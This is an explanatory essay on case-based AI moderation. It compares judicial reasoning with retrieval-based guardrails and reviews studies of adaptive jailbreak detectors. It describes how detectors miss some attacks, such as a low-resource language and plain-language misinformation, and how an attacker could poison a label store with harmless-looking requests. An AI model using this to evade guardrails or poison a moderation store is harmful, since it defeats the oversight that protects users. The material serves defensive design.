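Courts have long had to decide cases unlike any earlier one, and several proposals for AI borrow from the courts' methods. Caputo compares three accounts of how judges reason in such cases.

H. L. A. Hart held that a legal rule has a core of clear meaning and an uncertain fringe, where a judge has to make a fresh choice by balancing competing interests. Ronald Dworkin thought that moral principles should guide that choice. His ideal judge discards any interpretation that doesn't fit the important past decisions or state a principle of justice, then picks the remaining one that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein puts more weight on analogy with particular cases, partly because people can often agree on an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reason for it.

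Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a judge reasoning by analogy, like a retrieval system, needs some criterion for which similarities matter, and the cases themselves don't supply it. The problem is worst when a new case is least like the precedents, because the judge can then choose almost any analogy. Sunstein accepts that some higher-level guidance is necessary but argues that broad principles can leave judges even freer. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court cited the general public welfare to justify forced sterilization.

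Suppose a daughter asks the bank for her dead father's balance. Because the money may now be hers, her request resembles "What is my account balance?", which the bank allows. But the account is in someone else's name, so it also resembles "Help me sign in as my ex-husband", which the bank refuses. The six stored labels don't show which resemblance matters. A principle such as "protect the account for whoever is legally entitled to it" works better because it leads the bank to ask for a death certificate and proof of authority.

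In their proposal, *Case Repositories*, Feng and colleagues expect that some queries will have no closely related precedent, and they leave these to future work. They say such queries will need to be added to the repository as new cases. That helps the next person who asks, but it doesn't settle how the system should answer the first person.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) specifies what to do when no retrieved case applies, but its rule is a poor one. The method retrieves the 15 nearest past decisions, and a person or a language model judges which ones apply. The most common decision among the selected cases becomes the verdict, with ties going to the nearest selected case. If none apply, the method treats all 15 as tied with zero votes, so it uses the nearest case's decision even though the judge has just rejected that case as a precedent. Sending these queries to a fallback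 would be a simple improvement, since an empty selection is already a sign that the store doesn't cover the query.

The method did well in tests where precedents were available. Chen and Zhang compared it with written guidelines on comment moderation in three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In four of the five groups, precedents raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points for human judges and 21 to 33 points for a language model. The gain depended on making the precedents binding, since people who saw the same cases but could decide freely did not do significantly better in those four groups than people using written guidelines. These results don't show that precedents beat written rules on queries without a relevant case, where binding a judge to the nearest case is riskiest.

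Caputo argues that case-based alignment does not yet specify how a model will extrapolate from its cases, and proposes combining cases with principles. People would first choose principles, then judge how each applies to examples generated by a language model. Where people who hold different principles choose the same outcome, the system would gain a firm precedent. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out whether this works. An operator could borrow from the proposal by storing the reason for each label, so that a reviewer can check whether the reason still holds for a distant query.

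### Return flagged queries to the store

A reviewer's answer to a flagged query can be stored as a new example, so gaps in coverage can close over time. Class-RAG's large gains from a few hundred added examples show how much this can help. Two recent systems automate parts of the process, though both retrain a classifier instead of adding to a retrieval store. They raise the same questions about what to flag and which labels to trust.

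In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a guardrail they developed after working with Transurban, a toll-road company. A small language model classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe. The system also measures how far the prompt's vector is from the average safe vector and the average unsafe one, using Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. If the smaller distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, the system flags the prompt and updates a small set of added parameters.

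On 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. A 99th-percentile cutoff should flag about 1%, so the new prompts probably had larger distances than the training prompts. This is why a conformal reference sample has to be separate from the training data. Precision was this high partly because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. At the same detection and false-flag rates, the bank would get about 480 correct flags and 3,450 false ones a day, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

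The guardrail reached its best defense against each type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for the larger LlamaGuard, and kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts. But every update used one of 992 attacks that the detector had correctly flagged. The experiment therefore didn't test updates based on false flags or on unusual but harmless requests, which would make up most of the bank's flags.

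*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guardrail at the security company Sangfor since April 2026. To look for new kinds of harmful content, the system computes each conversation's average cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples. It flags conversations that score above a threshold, which is the 99th percentile of the same score computed for the training examples, excluding each example from its own neighbors. The system recomputes this threshold after every update. It groups the flagged conversations into clusters and sends a cluster to the security team only when it has at least 30 members.

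If the team confirms a new threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system retrains the guardrail on them. For a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples cover the same topic, like the harmless twins used in hold-out tests. Retraining needs both kinds of example because the old guardrail could miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, and on a new role-play attack it wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless prompts.

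In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The six that Ming and colleagues describe in detail took 16 to 24 hours each, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The system failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the case went back to the team. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two categories of misinformation written in ordinary language because its detector raised no alarm.

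These results provide little evidence of how well the distance score finds gaps, because the security team collects new jailbreak techniques itself, and Ming and colleagues say that new harmful categories surface mainly through customers. The minimum cluster size also delays the response to rare queries. If one in ten thousand of the bank's queries concerns a dead customer's account and the detector catches 80% of them, a cluster of 30 forms in about four days. For a topic that makes up one query in a million, a cluster that size would take more than a year to form. The bank should therefore also review some flagged queries individually, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

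### Keep wrong and planted labels out

A wrong label does more damage in an empty region than in a crowded one, because no other examples outvote it. It also makes the region look covered. If a reviewer mistakenly labels the ransom note "allow", the next ransom note will have a very close neighbor and a good coverage score, so the system will allow it without flagging it.

An attacker can try to cause this by sending many odd but harmless-looking requests, waiting for the operator to store them as "allow", and then sending a harmful request that is close to them. Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each new threat, and they accept the extra work because it makes the system harder to poison. The operator can also limit how many examples come from one account, and record who approved each label so that a bad batch is easy to remove.

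Having several people label the first examples in a new region also helps. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Reviewers who share a misunderstanding of the policy will not err independently, so the real improvement may be smaller. The system's own verdict should never be used as the label. Neither should a refusal by the fallback, because it may reflect caution rather than a judgment that the request was wrong.

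Flagged queries also show only part of what the store lacks. Reviewing them never turns up the 100 queries a day that the bank's detector misses, so the bank should label a random sample of unflagged queries too. About one in 986 of those is uncovered, so a sample of 3,000 would typically contain three. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but any that turn up may reveal a kind of query the detector misses.
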